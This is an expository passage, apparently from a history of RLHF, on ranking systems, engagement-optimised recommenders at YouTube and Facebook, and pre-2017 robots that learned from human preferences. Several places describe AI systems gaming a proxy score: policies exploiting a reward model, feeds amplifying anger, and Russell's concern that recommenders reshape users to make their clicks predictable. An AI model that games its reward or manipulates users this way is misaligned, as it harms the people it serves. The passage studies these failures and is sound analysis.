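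The larger difference is that these programs use the score only to choose among existing options, while RLHF trains a policy to produce outputs that score well. RankNet sorts pages that already exist, and Tesauro's program picks from about 20 legal moves. A ranker that gives too much credit to pages that repeat the query in their titles will rank those pages too high, but it can't write a page that repeats the query fifty times. A policy trained against the same score could learn to write one. People who want more visitors do write pages to suit search engines, but they have to guess what raises a page's score, whereas a policy in RLHF gets the reward model's score for every attempt.

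*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, had learned from expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. After 200,000 games, a version of TD-Gammon given only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's expert-designed features, TD-Gammon played much better than Neurogammon. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

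TD-Gammon chose moves to raise its own score, as a policy does in RLHF, but it didn't need human preferences because the rules of backgammon determine who wins. If it overrated a position, it would move towards that position, lose games and lower its estimate. A reward model that overrates a kind of summary isn't corrected until people compare more summaries.

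## Recommender systems trained on clicks and viewing time

A recommender system chooses films, products or posts for each user. It gets new evidence every time somebody clicks, buys or keeps watching, whereas a reward model has to wait for labellers. But this implicit feedback shows what people do, which can differ from what they want. AI alignment researchers often cite recommender systems as a warning, because they were an early case of machine learning optimising a proxy for what people want on a huge scale.

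### From star ratings to viewing habits

Most early research on recommender systems used star ratings, which show what people dislike as well as what they like. But many users never rate anything, and some services can't ask them to. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), by Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky, addressed this problem for a digital television service that recorded only which channel each set-top box was tuned to.

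"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) argues that viewing time is not a kind of rating. Someone who has never watched a show may dislike it or never have heard of it, and someone whose television is on may be asleep. People also don't always watch more of what they like more, since a person may see her favourite film once and watch a fairly good series every week. Repeated viewing does make it more certain that she likes the series to some degree.

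They therefore turned each observation into two numbers. The preference *p* is 1 if the viewer has watched any of the show and 0 if she hasn't. The confidence *c* depends on *r*, the number of times she has watched it in full:

*c* = 1 + 40*r*

A show she has watched twice gets a confidence of 81, and one she has never watched gets 1. The program then learns a list of numbers for each viewer and each show. To predict a preference, it multiplies the matching entries in the two lists and adds up the results. Its training penalty for each viewer and show is:

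penalty = *c* × (*p* − prediction)²

If the program predicts 0.6 for a show she has watched once, the penalty is 41 × 0.4², or about 6.6. For a show she has never watched, the same prediction has a penalty of 0.36. This smaller penalty lets the program predict that she will like shows she hasn't seen, as a recommender needs to do. Because it relies on the habits of other viewers, it cannot score a show that nobody has watched, whereas RankNet can score new items.

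Hu and colleagues trained the program on four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and tested it on the following week, leaving out shows each household had already watched. They used a logarithmic version of the confidence formula because some boxes had recorded the same show hundreds of times. When the program ranked shows from most to least recommended, the ones people went on to watch were on average 8.6% of the way down the list. The figure was 10.5% without the confidence weights, 13.4% when the program predicted the raw amount of viewing, and 16.5% when shows were ranked by popularity.

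They added that predicting behaviour "is not the purpose of a recommender system", which should lead people to things they would not have found otherwise. They thought measuring this would require in-depth studies of users.

### Purchases as comparisons

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012), first presented in 2009, turned implicit feedback into comparisons. If a customer bought a kettle and not a toaster, its method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, assumes that she prefers the kettle. It makes no assumption about her preference between two products she bought, or between two she didn't. The method learns a score for each product for each customer, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as RankNet plus a term that discourages large weights. The paper cites RankNet but not Bradley and Terry.

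If every unbought product were labelled a rejection, a program flexible enough to fit those labels perfectly would score all of them zero, including the ones the customer would buy next. The new method never compares two unbought products during training, so it can still rank them.

One test used 426,612 purchases by 10,000 customers from a range of 4,000 products. Pairing each purchase with every product the same customer didn't buy gives well over a billion comparisons, none of which the customers had actually made. Joachims counted a search result as rejected only if the user had probably passed over it, but these customers may never have seen the products they were assumed to have rejected.

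On a sample of Netflix data with the star ratings removed, the new method matched the earlier confidence-weighted approach using 8 numbers for each user and each film instead of 128. The test measured how often a program ranked a hidden choice above an unchosen item, which favoured the new method because it trains for nearly the same thing. Even simple personalised methods beat the best possible single ranking for all users. A standard reward model is not personalised, so it gives a summary the same score whoever will read it.

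### How recommendations shape their own data

Once a recommender is in use, it affects the data it will learn from next:

1. The system records what users do with the items it shows them.
2. It fits a model that predicts clicks, viewing time or comments.
3. It scores the available items for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones.
4. Users respond, and the system trains on their responses.

Suppose each of two videos would get clicks from 10% of the people who see it. The system shows each to 20 people, and by luck one gets three clicks and the other none. If it then shows only the first, it will never collect evidence that the second is just as popular. Position bias adds to the problem, because people click more on items near the top, where the system puts the ones it already favours. Showing some items at random helps, but it makes some recommendations worse.

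The people who make videos and posts are also part of the feedback loop, because they see how many views, likes and shares each item gets and make more of whatever does well. With thousands of publishers doing this, the platform as a whole starts to resemble a policy trained against a reward model.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

In 2011 YouTube's engineers set a machine-learning recommender to maximise clicks, and views surged, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. But people often moved quickly from one video to the next, partly because the recommendations were a poor match for what they wanted. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on several promising titles and find only fans in their bedrooms talking about the tennis. YouTube admitted in 2012 that it had been rewarding videos that attracted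 clicks over those that kept people watching, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

YouTube switched to ranking its suggested videos by watch time in March 2012. Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported a similar change to search that October. The system favoured videos that led to more viewing overall, including what the person watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found.

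Ranking videos by watch time gave misleading titles less of an advantage, but it also counted time that people regretted. Cristos Goodrow, who had run YouTube's recommendation system since 2011, later wrote on the company's blog that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on those rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers don't answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given, and tested its predictions on survey answers left out of training. The model does much the same job as a reward model, although it learns from absolute ratings instead of comparisons.

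A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that recommendations had focused on satisfaction since 2016. But Fortune reported that the company was still developing a measure of "quality watch time" to guide decisions across the business.

Surveys have limits too, as Goodrow pointed out, because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge a sample, and a model extends their judgments to the rest. YouTube reported that Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

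### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook's users were commenting, liking and sharing less in 2017. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would try to help people have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. He cited research on wellbeing and expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to Congress show that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement.

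According to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook staff had just over a month to work out the new measure. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. To predict which kinds would lead people to post more, they also used experiments that gave people extra likes or comments. A like became worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a comment of reasonable length 30. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

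On this scale, 20 long comments by strangers earn 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points, which is more than 100 likes from friends earn, even if the comments are insults. The survey covered kinds of interaction, and the document describing it doesn't mention questions about the content of posts or comments.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an email in which Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that divisive posts were spreading after the change while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One BuzzFeed list about white people had received 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The social media staff of one Polish party estimated that the change had led them to increase negative posts from half of their output to 80%. Facebook's surveys in the summer of 2018 found that many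 users thought their feeds had got worse.

Peretti had a stake in this because BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and the new ranking gave the parties a convenient excuse for attacking their opponents. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook about a year later, but cautioned that this might have happened without the new ranking. A Facebook spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Still, the parties' account matches what the company's researchers heard in several countries, and the point scale gave publishers an obvious reason to provoke arguments.

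The "angry" emoji is a clearer case of a signal that Facebook misread. In 2017 Facebook's ranking counted it as five likes, the same as any other emoji reaction. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Zuckerberg encouraged people to use it to show dislike, although this made Facebook show them more posts of the same kind. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Facebook cut the emoji's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall.

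Other fixes met more resistance. Facebook's system had been boosting posts that it predicted would be reshared in long chains. In 2020 the company removed this boost for political and health topics, after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further. She reported that Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, partly to improve wellbeing, but a drop in this measure was now grounds for rejecting a change with the same aim.

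The company eventually reduced the weight of comments and shares for political posts worldwide in July 2022, according to its log of changes, *Political Content in Feeds* by Stepanov and Gupta (2021). In 2023 it gave more weight to surveys about which posts people found informative or worth their time.

### Do recommenders change people, or exploit their impulses?

YouTube and Facebook each chose a measure that correlated with user satisfaction, then optimised it until it no longer did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a program rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so a program might push users towards extremes without understanding politics or any engineer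 intending it.

Training a recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a year would reward it for changing what users want, whereas training it only to predict the next click would not. YouTube's 2012 goal was somewhere between the two, because it counted later videos as well as the current one. Engineers can add similar pressure by keeping whichever version of a system makes people use it most over several months.

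Engagement can also be a misleading measure of what users want when their preferences don't change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. Their model gives each user an impulsive self, which reaches for the next item, and a reflective self, whose preferences count as what the user really wants.

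Suppose a woman's reflective self gets 1.5 units of value from each video until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Each video also costs her 1 unit, the value of whatever else she could have done. After each video, there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that her impulsive self starts the next video before she can decide. The expected length of her visit is:

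videos = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term counts the videos she wanted, and the second counts those she watched after she had had enough. Each of the first kind leaves her 0.5 units better off and each of the second kind leaves her 1 unit worse off. If *q* is 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that impulse takes over (*p*) | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
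| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

As the platform becomes harder to put down, her visits get longer and she benefits less from them. At 0.9 her reflective self expects to lose by visiting, so she stops using the platform altogether. A company that measured only the length of visits would think the platform was steadily improving until she quit. But longer visits can also come with a greater benefit to her. If better videos raise *q* to about 0.93 and impulse plays no part, she again watches about 14 videos per visit, but her benefit is about 7 units instead of 1.

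The platform in this model already tries to make its users happy, so better intentions would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend finding out which content is like crisps and which is like salad, because engagement is a reasonable guide for the salad-like content.

### Testing the warning

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of whether engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the site's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The participants then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

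The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. People slightly preferred its choices of tweets in general but wanted its political tweets less, so engagement was a poor guide mainly for politics. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a similar argument from an internal Facebook presentation in 2018, that people like ranked feeds more than chronological ones.

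The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They reported how they felt immediately after each tweet, so the audit shows a gap between engagement and stated preference, but not whether anyone's opinions changed for long.

Evidence that YouTube leads people to extremism is weaker than critics once supposed. Milli and colleagues cite several studies that found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites. One, by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), used browsing data from 2020, after YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos, so it can't show what the earlier system did.

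Experiments on social media feeds have had mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for up to three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on hostility between parties. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

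The experiment on X is good evidence that a feed's effects can persist after it is turned off, though large, lasting changes in users remain unproven. The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to make people more predictable, as Russell feared, because promoting certain accounts would be enough to explain the result.

These experiments also don't measure how ranking changes what people post, one of the effects that worried Facebook's staff. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else keeps posting as before. If engagement ranking makes a Polish party write angrier posts, people in both groups may see them, so comparing the groups won't reveal the harm.

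### Ranking by surveys and by values

One fix is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by building each participant a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. These feeds contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and fewer tweets came from political opponents.

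The simulation may have had few civil tweets by political opponents to offer, because it drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement. Agan and colleagues found the opposite on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. People may endorse favouring their own side in politics but not their own race or religion.

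Survey answers are also scarce compared with clicks, so a platform has to predict most of them, as YouTube does. The prediction is a new proxy that can fail in its own way.

Value-based ranking scores posts partly by a social aim, such as reducing hostility between parties. Milli and colleagues tried a mild version: when a reader wanted two tweets equally, a tweet without hostility to the reader's political opponents ranked above one with it. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version on real X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign, using a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Moving those posts down for ten days warmed people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled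 those feelings by a similar amount.

Two points is a small change, though ten days is a short time. The method also requires somebody to decide which posts are harmful, and Facebook's staff disagreed about which ones were. When they debated the angry emoji, one employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

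## Robots taught by preferences before 2017

A robot in a laboratory usually learns from one person, who soon tires of watching it, while a recommender system can learn from millions of clicks a day. Between 2009 and 2017, several groups of researchers tried to train robots and simulated machines with as few human judgments as possible. Unlike RankNet, their systems used the judgments to change how a machine behaved, and several also chose their questions carefully.

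These researchers turned to human judgments because rewards are hard to write down. Daniel, Viering and colleagues point out in *Active Reward Learning* (2014) that engineers have devised many formulas for the stability of a robot's grip, yet robots grasp better when they learn from a person who moves their joints into place. Some tasks have no natural numerical reward, and Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues observe in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012) that people often make one up because the usual algorithms need it. For example, someone training a program to choose drug doses has to decide how many points it should lose when a patient dies. Any figure is fairly arbitrary, and its effect on the treatment is hard to predict without trying it.

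### Learning a reward from demonstrations

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from an expert's performance of a task. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) summarises a later version, in which engineers choose features that describe each run, such as average speed, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. The program then searches for weights that score the expert's run above its own. This applies Utgoff's rule to whole runs instead of single positions.

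Suppose an expert driver averages 60 km/h and never leaves the road, while the program averages 80 km/h and leaves it five times. The expert's run scores higher only if the reward subtracts more for leaving the road once than it adds for an extra 4 km/h. The program trains a new policy on a reward that meets this condition, compares that policy with the expert too, and repeats. The expert must score higher by a clear margin, because otherwise a reward that is the same everywhere would qualify, and it would make every policy equally good.

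A demonstration therefore works like a comparison in which the expert's behavior is always preferred. But some tasks are very hard to demonstrate. To demonstrate a movement for a robot arm, a person has to specify the position of the whole arm, not just the hand, at every moment, according to Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. Demonstration is harder still in swarm robotics, which uses many small robots together, because an engineer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what each robot should do.

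People can often recognise a better attempt even when they can't produce one. Preference-based methods therefore have a person judge the machine's attempts instead of demonstrating the task.

### Approval and disapproval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train programs by pressing one key to approve and another to disapprove. Their system, TAMER, uses these absolute ratings to learn what is in effect a reward model. The model predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of each possible action, and TAMER takes the action with the highest prediction.

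The prediction is a weighted sum of features, with *w* as the list of weights. After each key press, the weights change in proportion to the surprise, as an Elo rating does:

change in *w* = step size × (trainer's signal − predicted signal) × features

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the trainer's immediate reaction. A trainer who sees a badly placed piece in the computer game Tetris already knows it will cause trouble later, so the program doesn't have to predict that.

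In fast tasks, people can't react to one action before the program takes the next. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak simulated car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the program acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people used TAMER to train programs to play Tetris, and by the third game the programs were clearing an average of 66 lines. In the studies Knox and Stone compared, programs that learned without a trainer had cleared five or fewer by then. The best of these eventually cleared more than 500,000, but needed thousands of games. The TAMER trainers mostly stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think their programs could improve further. In Mountain Car, programs trained by 19 people beat a well-tuned reinforcement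 learning program for the first five attempts, after which it caught up. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, so a move they approved of early on may get no approval later. This should affect comparisons less because, as Pollitt argued about examiners, a judge's strictness applies to both items being compared and cancels out.

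### Comparing one run with another

Two groups introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's group used a method that compares actions. From a given situation, the program tries each possible action, follows its current policy to the end, and compares the outcomes. It learns to rank the actions, adopts a policy of choosing the top-ranked one, and repeats the process. No person took part. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli note that the 2011 version relied on a known reward.

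The other group, at Université Paris-Sud, wanted to train swarm robots. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had an expert compare whole runs. The robot grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the share of time it spent in each cluster, so engineers didn't have to design features. A run's score was a weighted sum of these shares. The test tasks were finding a place in a maze and making two robots move in step.

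Akrour and colleagues hoped to need between a few dozen and a couple of hundred comparisons. Their next system, APRIL, reduced this by choosing more carefully which run to show. Suppose a small wheeled robot has three clusters of readings, which a person would recognise as touching a wall, crossing open floor and being near a lamp. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the expert cares about only one of the three. A full loop then has four steps:

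1. The robot demonstrates a run with 20% of its time at the wall, 70% on open floor and 10% near the lamp. Its best earlier run was 60% wall and 40% floor.
2. The expert says that the new run is better, so it becomes the best so far.
3. The program rules out weights that contradict her. If only time at the wall counted, the old run would have won by 0.6 to 0.2. The other two possibilities both fit, and the program treats them as equally likely.
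4. The program tries out new policies by itself and picks one to demonstrate next.

Suppose the program has two candidates for the next demonstration. Run X is 10% wall and 90% floor, and run Y is 20% wall, 30% floor and 50% lamp.

| Run | Score if floor counts | Score if lamp counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

X has the highest average, but APRIL also allows for the expert's answer, because the robot will keep whichever run she prefers:

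value of showing a run = average of max(its score, best run's score)

This is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5 for X and (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6 for Y, so the robot demonstrates Y. Either run would reveal what the expert wants, but there is more to gain from Y if she cares about the lamp.

Averaging over the infinitely many possible weights would take too long, so Akrour and colleagues instead fitted the weights twice for each candidate, once as if the expert would prefer it and once as if she wouldn't. They gave more importance to whichever answer fitted her earlier ones more easily. The fitting method was a version of Joachims's Ranking SVM.

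They tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a drug dose each month to keep both the tumour and the drug's toxicity low. On both tasks, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only about seven rounds on Mountain Car and two on the cancer task, but it started with an expert's demonstration. A formula replaced the expert in these tests, so the comparisons had none of the inconsistency that fatigue or a change of mind can cause in a person.

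Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, allowed for mistakes. If *z* is the true gap between two runs, and *δ* is the largest gap at which the user might choose wrongly, their model gives the probability of preferring the first run as:

*P* = (*δ* + *z*) / 2*δ*, for *z* between −*δ* and *δ*

With *δ* at 0.2 and a gap of 0.1, the user picks the better run 75% of the time. Unlike in the Bradley–Terry model, the user always picks the better run once the gap exceeds *δ*. The program treats *δ* as varying from one comparison to the next, so that one bad mistake doesn't permanently rule out the right weights.

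With simulated users, the system learned to balance a pole on a cart after an average of two comparisons and to keep a bicycle upright after about 15. Akrour and colleagues also tested it on a real Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, which learned to reach a target position such as a raised hand. The Nao needed 10 comparisons when the task had 13 possible states and 24 comparisons when it had 20 states. They don't say who judged the Nao's attempts.

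They also found that simulated users made more mistakes when the program's estimate of their competence was too low. With a low estimate, the program learns less from each answer, so it keeps showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart. If the estimate is higher, the program soon shows runs that differ clearly, and the user's error rate falls.

### Short clips and better questions

APRIL's expert had to watch long runs. Wilson and colleagues instead showed pairs of short clips, mostly 10 or 20 steps long, that began in the same situation. Their bicycle clips had 300 steps but covered only a few seconds of riding.

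Their program learned a policy directly, without learning a reward. It assumed that the expert has a target behaviour in mind and prefers the clip that is closer to it. If *d* is the expected distance between a clip and what the target policy would have done, then:

P(A over B) = Φ((*d*(B) − *d*(A)) / *σ*)

Here Φ is the normal curve that Thurstone used, and *σ* measures the noise in the expert's answers. If clip A is 2 units from the target, clip B is 3 units away and *σ* is 1, the expert picks A 84% of the time. The program keeps a sample of policies that fit the answers so far, and chooses new questions in one of two ways:

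- Query by disagreement draws two policies from the sample and runs both from the same starting point. If the resulting clips differ enough, it shows them to the expert.
- Expected belief change generates many pairs of clips and picks the pair whose answer should most alter the probabilities of the different policies.

In Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Random policies often behaved almost identically, so comparing them taught the program little. But choosing questions instead of asking random ones made little difference for the bicycle, or for a simulated gymnast that needed only 25 random questions. Expected belief change was usually slightly better than query by disagreement, but took about ten times as long to compute. A separate program with a hand-designed target policy gave all the answers.

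Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons to teach a simulated car to drive. They point out that people find some behaviour, such as aggressive driving manoeuvres, hard to demonstrate or score. Their reward was a weighted sum of driving features, and each answer made some sets of weights less plausible. The program looked for the question that would remove the largest volume of possible weights.

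For example, if one answer to a question would rule out 90% of the remaining weights and the other would rule out 10%, the program is guaranteed to remove only 10%. A question that divides the weights equally removes half of them whatever the answer, and ten such questions would leave less than a thousandth. Because people make mistakes, the program lowers the probability of the contradicted weights instead of deleting them.

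Their program also created the two driving sequences for each question, whereas other methods pick from a fixed list. In simulation, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't create their own questions or didn't choose them at all. Sadigh and colleagues then tested it with real people. They wanted to learn the reward itself, a slightly different aim from APRIL's, which was to find a good policy and learn only as much about the reward as that required.

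### Teaching real robot arms

Jain and colleagues taught Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to move groceries through a checkout. The researchers, who included Joachims, compared the problem to web search, where users can't name the best page for a query but can click on a better one. Similarly, Baxter's users only had to show it an improvement, not the best movement. They could look through its planned movements in order and click the first that was better than the robot's top choice, or push the arm into a better position by hand.

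The score was again a weighted sum, and each correction changed the weights by the difference between the two movements' lists of features, *F*:

new *w* = old *w* + *F*(improved movement) − *F*(robot's movement)

If the robot passes a knife close to a vase of flowers and the user moves its arm further away, the weights shift towards keeping sharp objects away from fragile ones. This also affects how the robot carries a knife past a glass. If each correction on average closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the user's ideal, the robot's average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* after *T* corrections. Halving the shortfall could therefore take four times as many corrections.

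An expert rated 1,300 movements from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings to score each method's top choice from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 0.57 for rules written by hand. A method that treated every correction as the user's ideal scored 0.45, because the corrections contradicted each other.

Five people with no connection to the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks. Each task took an average of three clicks, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes. On average, they rated the results of their own training 3.8 out of 5 and the results of other people's training about 3.6. Two of the five preferred the others' results to their own, so the study gives little evidence that each user needed a personal score. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues,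 2016) extended the method to PR2, a household robot.

Daniel and colleagues used a real robot arm with a five-fingered hand, and had an expert rate each grasp between −1,000 and 1,000 instead of comparing grasps. They rejected comparisons because each one gives at most one bit of information and can't show that one grasp is far better than another. They cited Miller's review, which found that people judging simple stimuli can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. They didn't test ratings against comparisons, and Shah and colleagues found that ratings can be much noisier than comparisons.

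The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It predicted the expert's rating from the forces on the robot's fingertips. After each round of 15 grasps, the program selected the most promising one, and the expert rated it only if the uncertainty of its predicted rating was more than three times the estimated noise in the expert's ratings. Most of the time, the policy learned from predicted ratings.

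The training algorithm limited how far the policy could move from the previous policy, much as the KL penalty in RLHF limits how far it can move from the original one. One advantage was that earlier ratings remained informative.

Daniel and colleagues ran three trials of 150 grasps each. The robot learned to pick up a small, heavy box with 6 ratings in one trial and 12 in another. In the remaining trial, a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find a new grip, which raised the number of ratings to 27. A simple handwritten reward also taught the robot to lift the box, but not to keep it the right way up. The reward learned from ratings then taught the robot to pick up a wooden pestle without new ratings. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) added a task in which a real robot swings up a pendulum.

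### What held these systems back

Together, these systems covered all five ingredients of RLHF. By 2014, Daniel and colleagues had four of the five working on a real robot, with ratings instead of comparisons. This supports the view that RLHF combined existing methods, but the earlier systems worked only on small problems, and many had never used feedback from a person.

| System | Feedback | What it learned | Who judged | Machine |
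|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER (2009) | Approval of recent actions | Weighted sum | 9 people for Tetris, 19 for Mountain Car | Simulated |
| APRIL (2012) | Comparisons of whole runs | Weighted sum | Formula | Simulated |
| Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Comparisons of clips | Policy, with no reward | Program | Simulated |
| Jain and colleagues (2013) | Improved movements | Weighted sum | 5 people | Real Baxter |
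| Daniel and colleagues (2014) | Ratings of grasps | Gaussian process | Human expert | Real arm and hand |
| *Programming by Feedback* (2014) | Comparisons of whole runs | Weighted sum | Simulated users; not stated for the Nao | Simulated, plus a real Nao |
| Sadigh and colleagues (2017) | Comparisons of driving | Weighted sum | Simulated and real people | Simulated car |

Akrour and colleagues also tested their approach on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

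A weighted sum needs few judgments because it has few weights to learn, but it can only reward what its features describe. Jain and colleagues designed 75 features for the movement and others for pairs of nearby objects, and assumed that the robot already had data on which objects were sharp or fragile. Daniel and colleagues did not use a weighted sum, but they still had to choose an input, and they chose fingertip forces. APRIL clustered the robot's readings automatically, but the number of clusters can grow exponentially as the robot distinguishes its readings more finely. A deep neural network can learn features from raw images, and Christiano and colleagues used this approach to train game-playing programs in 2017.

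Most of the simulated machines were also very simple. Two numbers describe the state of Mountain Car, and four describe the bicycle. The real arms had many joints, but their programs solved easier problems than controlling every joint from moment to moment. Jain and colleagues' program learned only to rank movements generated by a standard planner, and the grasping policy chose one set of 15 joint settings for each attempt.

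Judging a whole run also wastes information. A single answer may cover 1,000 steps of Mountain Car, but Akrour and colleagues recognised that an expert might dislike a run because of one fragment. Short clips make it clearer what the expert is judging, but someone has to choose useful starting points. Wilson and colleagues started their bicycle clips close to balanced, because from most other positions the bicycle falls over whatever the rider does.

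Simulated judges let researchers repeat an experiment dozens of times, but they make only the mistakes researchers program into them. The simulated judges in APRIL and in the clip experiments also used a fixed formula or target, so researchers couldn't use them to test what happens when a person's standards change, as Knox and Stone suspected they do. Daniel and colleagues did find, however, that a robot learned similarly from a programmed expert and a human one on a simulated reaching task.

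### Robotics after 2017

Roboticists continued to work on the shortage of human judgments. Choosing the best question after every answer can leave a person waiting, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) introduced a way to choose several questions at once. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) modeled the reward with a Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum, as Daniel and colleagues had done, but trained it on comparisons. Researchers also used demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it, and tested this on a Fetch, a real robot with an arm on a wheeled base.

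Some recent work on preference-based reinforcement learning targets generative models instead of robots. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2026), Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study how to find the best policy from comparisons of whole trajectories, such as multi-turn conversations. They start with comparisons people have already made, which may be biased or fail to cover the behaviour that matters, and then collect new ones. They learn directly from comparisons because a learned reward model can be wrong and is vulnerable to reward hacking.

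## The 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind

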